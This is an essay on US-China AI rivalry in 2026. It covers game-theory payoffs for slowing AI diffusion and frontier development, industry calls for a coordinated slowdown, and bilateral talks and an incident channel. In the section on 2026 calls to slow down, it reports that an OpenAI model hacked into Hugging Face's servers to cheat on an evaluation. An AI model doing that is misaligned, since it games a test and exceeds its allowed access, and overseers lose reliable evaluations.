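American opinion seems to lie between the two kinds of penalty. Support for limits on AI fell sharply in the 2024 poll that warned people about China, so part of the penalty depends on China. But a majority in Change Research's 2026 poll preferred stricter rules even if China took the lead.

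### Pressure on diffusion, and a head start

If the public punishes only diffusion, we can model the game by using the same table twice, once for diffusion and once for frontier development. With no penalties, each country gets 2 in each contest, for a total of 4. If the Chinese leader faces a penalty above 1 for rapid diffusion and the American leader faces none, the United States gets 4 in diffusion and China gets 1. Both still get 2 at the frontier, so the totals are 6 for the United States and 3 for China. If both leaders face the penalty, each country gets 3 in diffusion and 2 at the frontier, and the race to build more capable models continues as before.

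That version overstates how much countries compete over AI diffusion. A hospital in Ohio that uses AI well takes nothing away from a hospital in Shanghai, so a country that slows diffusion mostly gives up benefits of its own. Diffusion and frontier development are also linked, because AI companies use sales of existing models to help pay for new ones, so a large enough drop in American demand would eventually slow frontier development as well.

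A head start also changes the game, because public pressure restrains the leading country more easily than the one behind. A country that is well ahead loses less by slowing alone and gains less by racing alone. Suppose slowing alone is worth 1.8 to the United States instead of 1, and racing alone 3.2 instead of 4. A penalty for racing of just over 0.2 is then enough to make slowing the better choice. A mutual slowdown, however, would leave China in second place. If that outcome is worth only 2 to China instead of 3, the penalty must exceed 2 to make slowing China's better choice whatever the United States does.

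The American head start has to be long compared with the delay. In January 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told PolitiFact that a Chinese company usually matches the best new American model in roughly 6 to 18 months. By October, DeepSeek's researchers put the gap at 3 to 6 months. If Chinese companies kept up their pace, the longest wait in Amodei's November plan, 90 days, would use up all of a 3-month lead and half of a 6-month one.

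The real loss would probably be smaller. American companies could keep working during the wait, because the plan would stop them only from using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Some Chinese companies also rely on distillation from American models, so a delay would slow them too. Repeated waits would threaten the American lead more than a single one, particularly if Chinese companies learned to do without American models.

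### The 2026 calls to slow down

The strongest demands to slow frontier development in 2026 came from inside the industry. Hajdari reports that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* the week after news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Hugging Face's servers to cheat on an evaluation. A day after publication, the count had passed 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers wanted the government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the research for the next generation of AI. They did not demand an immediate pause.

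AI company leaders were already publishing their own plans. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes three from July. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. Jensen Huang of Nvidia defended open models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation. Those controls are meant to answer the objection that safety rules restrain only Americans, since they would make it harder for China to race ahead while testing slowed American companies.

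On September 12 Amodei went further and said the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up. Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed, although Musk had lobbied against the executive order four months earlier. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google support a *coordinated* slowdown. Coordination matters because companies face the same choice as countries in the example above. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to the others.

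Trump refused the next day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no details. A lead can also be a reason to slow down, since the country in front has more time to spare. But that reason only matters to someone who thinks the dangers justify a delay, and Trump said the warnings were about "things that won't happen".

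It is hard to know how much the public influenced these calls. AI had become an election issue by September, and executives who expect new laws have good reason to help write them. Trump's allies dismissed the calls as overblown or self-serving. But the employees' letter followed a security failure, and its signers asked to slow work that most voters never see. Public anger probably made the calls safer to issue but was probably not their main cause.

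### What Beijing says about slowing down

China's government has repeatedly called for cooperation on AI safety but has not offered to slow development. After Trump visited Beijing in May, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the two countries needed to work together to "promote the development and improve the governance of AI", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

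Beijing is also building its own institutions, such as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Xi launched at a conference in Shanghai on July 17. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. Xi also told the conference that open-source AI was a "historic opportunity". A commitment to open models would make a slowdown harder to enforce, because no government can recall a model that people around the world have downloaded.

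China does take some risks seriously. In 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the first international agreement on AI safety, and its companies must pass government safety and content reviews before releasing a model. Hajdari notes that those reviews don't cover changes made after release, and that many Chinese companies lack the computing power for extensive safety training.

This position makes sense for a country that is behind. A mutual slowdown would preserve the American lead, while talks about accidents would require few concessions from China. Asia Times (2026) reports that many Chinese commentators think that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that more American restrictions would only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency.

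The Chinese public isn't demanding a different policy. Only about a quarter of respondents to the 2023 survey supported a pause, and nothing since then suggests that most people privately want Xi to slow frontier development.

### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time. In May they agreed to hold government talks on AI. Negotiators held the first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents.

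The United States and China did not settle on a name for the technology. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) keeps the term "AI". More seriously, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Two months later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still didn't say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

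In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

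The third meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, produced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent told CNBC that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

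These agreements could still prevent a disaster. An early warning about a runaway AI agent could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. But like the 1963 test ban, the agreements address a danger that both governments recognize, while allowing the competition to continue. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Is only one side holding back?

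Neither Congress nor local data center bans have slowed American AI companies much so far. The argument that public pressure restrains only the United States is therefore more convincing as a warning than as a description of 2026. American voters can force their government to restrict frontier companies, and no comparable force is pushing Beijing to restrict its own.

The same argument leaves out the restraint China has already accepted in AI diffusion. Beijing paused robotaxi permits, made some dismissals more expensive and told officials to control the pace of AI in labor-intensive industries. Scanlon's account fits these decisions well, though she says it remains to be seen whether they will slow diffusion overall. There is also strong pressure to speed it up, because China's working-age population is shrinking and officials see rapid diffusion as essential to growth.

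China may be able to keep protecting workers for longer than its competitors expect. Twenty-five years ago, its factories competed with many others for low-priced orders and would have struggled to keep employing workers whom machines could replace. Sheehan suggests that China's dominance of global supply chains may have eased that pressure. If so, slower automation would hurt its exporters less, and Beijing could give in to public anger more often.

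Klaassen and McDonald's first argument for a Chinese lead in diffusion is that people in China trust AI more. They cite a 2025 Edelman survey in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. But distrust doesn't stop most Americans from using AI, and even among heavy users, most want more regulation.

Klaassen and McDonald's evidence on adoption is also mixed. They report that 40% of American and European firms use AI in their work, while official figures show that just over 30% of China's larger manufacturers had adopted any by the end of 2025. The definitions differ, but these figures give little reason to think China is years ahead. They also describe Tsinghua University's Agent Hospital as treating thousands of patients a day in 2024, but at that time it was a simulation in which both the doctors and the patients were software.

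China has 18 fully automated port terminals and is building 27 more, while the American dockworkers' contract keeps such terminals out of many US ports. American dockworkers have an independent union that can strike, and Chinese dockworkers don't. Surveys of trust can't explain the difference in automation.

Klaassen and McDonald conclude that independent testing and worker protections would speed up the spread of AI in the United States by making people trust it, which Sacks would dispute. Managers might well buy more AI if someone reliable had tested it. But comparisons between countries can't show that rules create trust, and a rule that makes it expensive to replace workers would slow some uses of AI no matter how much people trusted it.

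### Could fear speed up the race?

Economic fear can increase support for nationalism. In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (2018), Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that Western European regions hit harder by Chinese imports shifted toward nationalist parties. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), they and Massimo Anelli found that workers more exposed to robots were more likely to vote for such parties. But these voters were not asking for more automation, and a nationalist who wants tariffs on Chinese goods may also want protection from American software.

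Fear of a rival's technology has sped up an arms race before. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans believed it was ahead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960 and expanded the American arsenal as president, even though the United States turned out to have more missiles. Americans who think China is ahead in AI are making a similar mistake, but so far this belief doesn't seem to have made them impatient for faster AI development.

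Politicians could still use that belief. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has called America "the superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest. A Chinese cyberattack that visibly hurt Americans would make such language much more persuasive, and could reduce the penalty for racing just when the race became most dangerous.

In China, the fear of being left behind probably already speeds up the adoption of AI. There is less evidence that economic fear makes Beijing more aggressive, the effect Brands and Beckley would expect. Youth unemployment has been high for years, yet in 2026 Xi agreed to talks and an incident channel, and his government responded to worry about jobs mainly by protecting some of them.

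### Do fear for jobs and fear of losing control lead to the same policies?

People worried about work mostly want different measures from people worried that AI will escape human control. The first group usually wants limits on how employers use AI, or help for those who lose out, while the second wants limits on how companies build and release it. The table compares some of the measures under discussion.

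| Measure | Protects jobs? | Helps keep AI under control? | What it mainly slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra severance for workers replaced by AI | Some | No | Diffusion |
| Reviews of job losses before a project starts | Possibly | No | Diffusion |
| Retraining | No, but may help people find new ones | No | Neither |
| Safety testing before release | Hardly | Yes | Frontier development |
| A wait before a stronger model helps build the next | Later on | Yes | Frontier development |
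| Limits on data centers | A little | A little, if they cover the whole country | Both |

The two causes can even conflict. Labor unions opposed the June draft bill in the House, which combined safety duties for frontier developers with preemption of state law. A government that wants tight control of frontier AI may also prefer to deal with a few large companies, the ones many workers trust least.

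Fear of job loss and fear of losing control of AI also affect diplomacy differently. A government can protect its own workers without a rival's cooperation, but an AI system that escaped control in either country could do damage in both. Fear of losing control therefore gives each government a reason to care how carefully the other behaves, and perhaps to offer something in return for restraint. The US-China talks deal with accidents, testing and weapons, and the agreements announced so far don't mention jobs.

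Fears about AI safety and job loss overlap most on automated AI research. If AI takes over the work of improving AI, more capable models will arrive sooner, and so will the job losses they cause. Slowing that process would give safety researchers and workers more time. It would not help translators or customer service agents whose work existing models can do, and they are the people most likely to be angry now.
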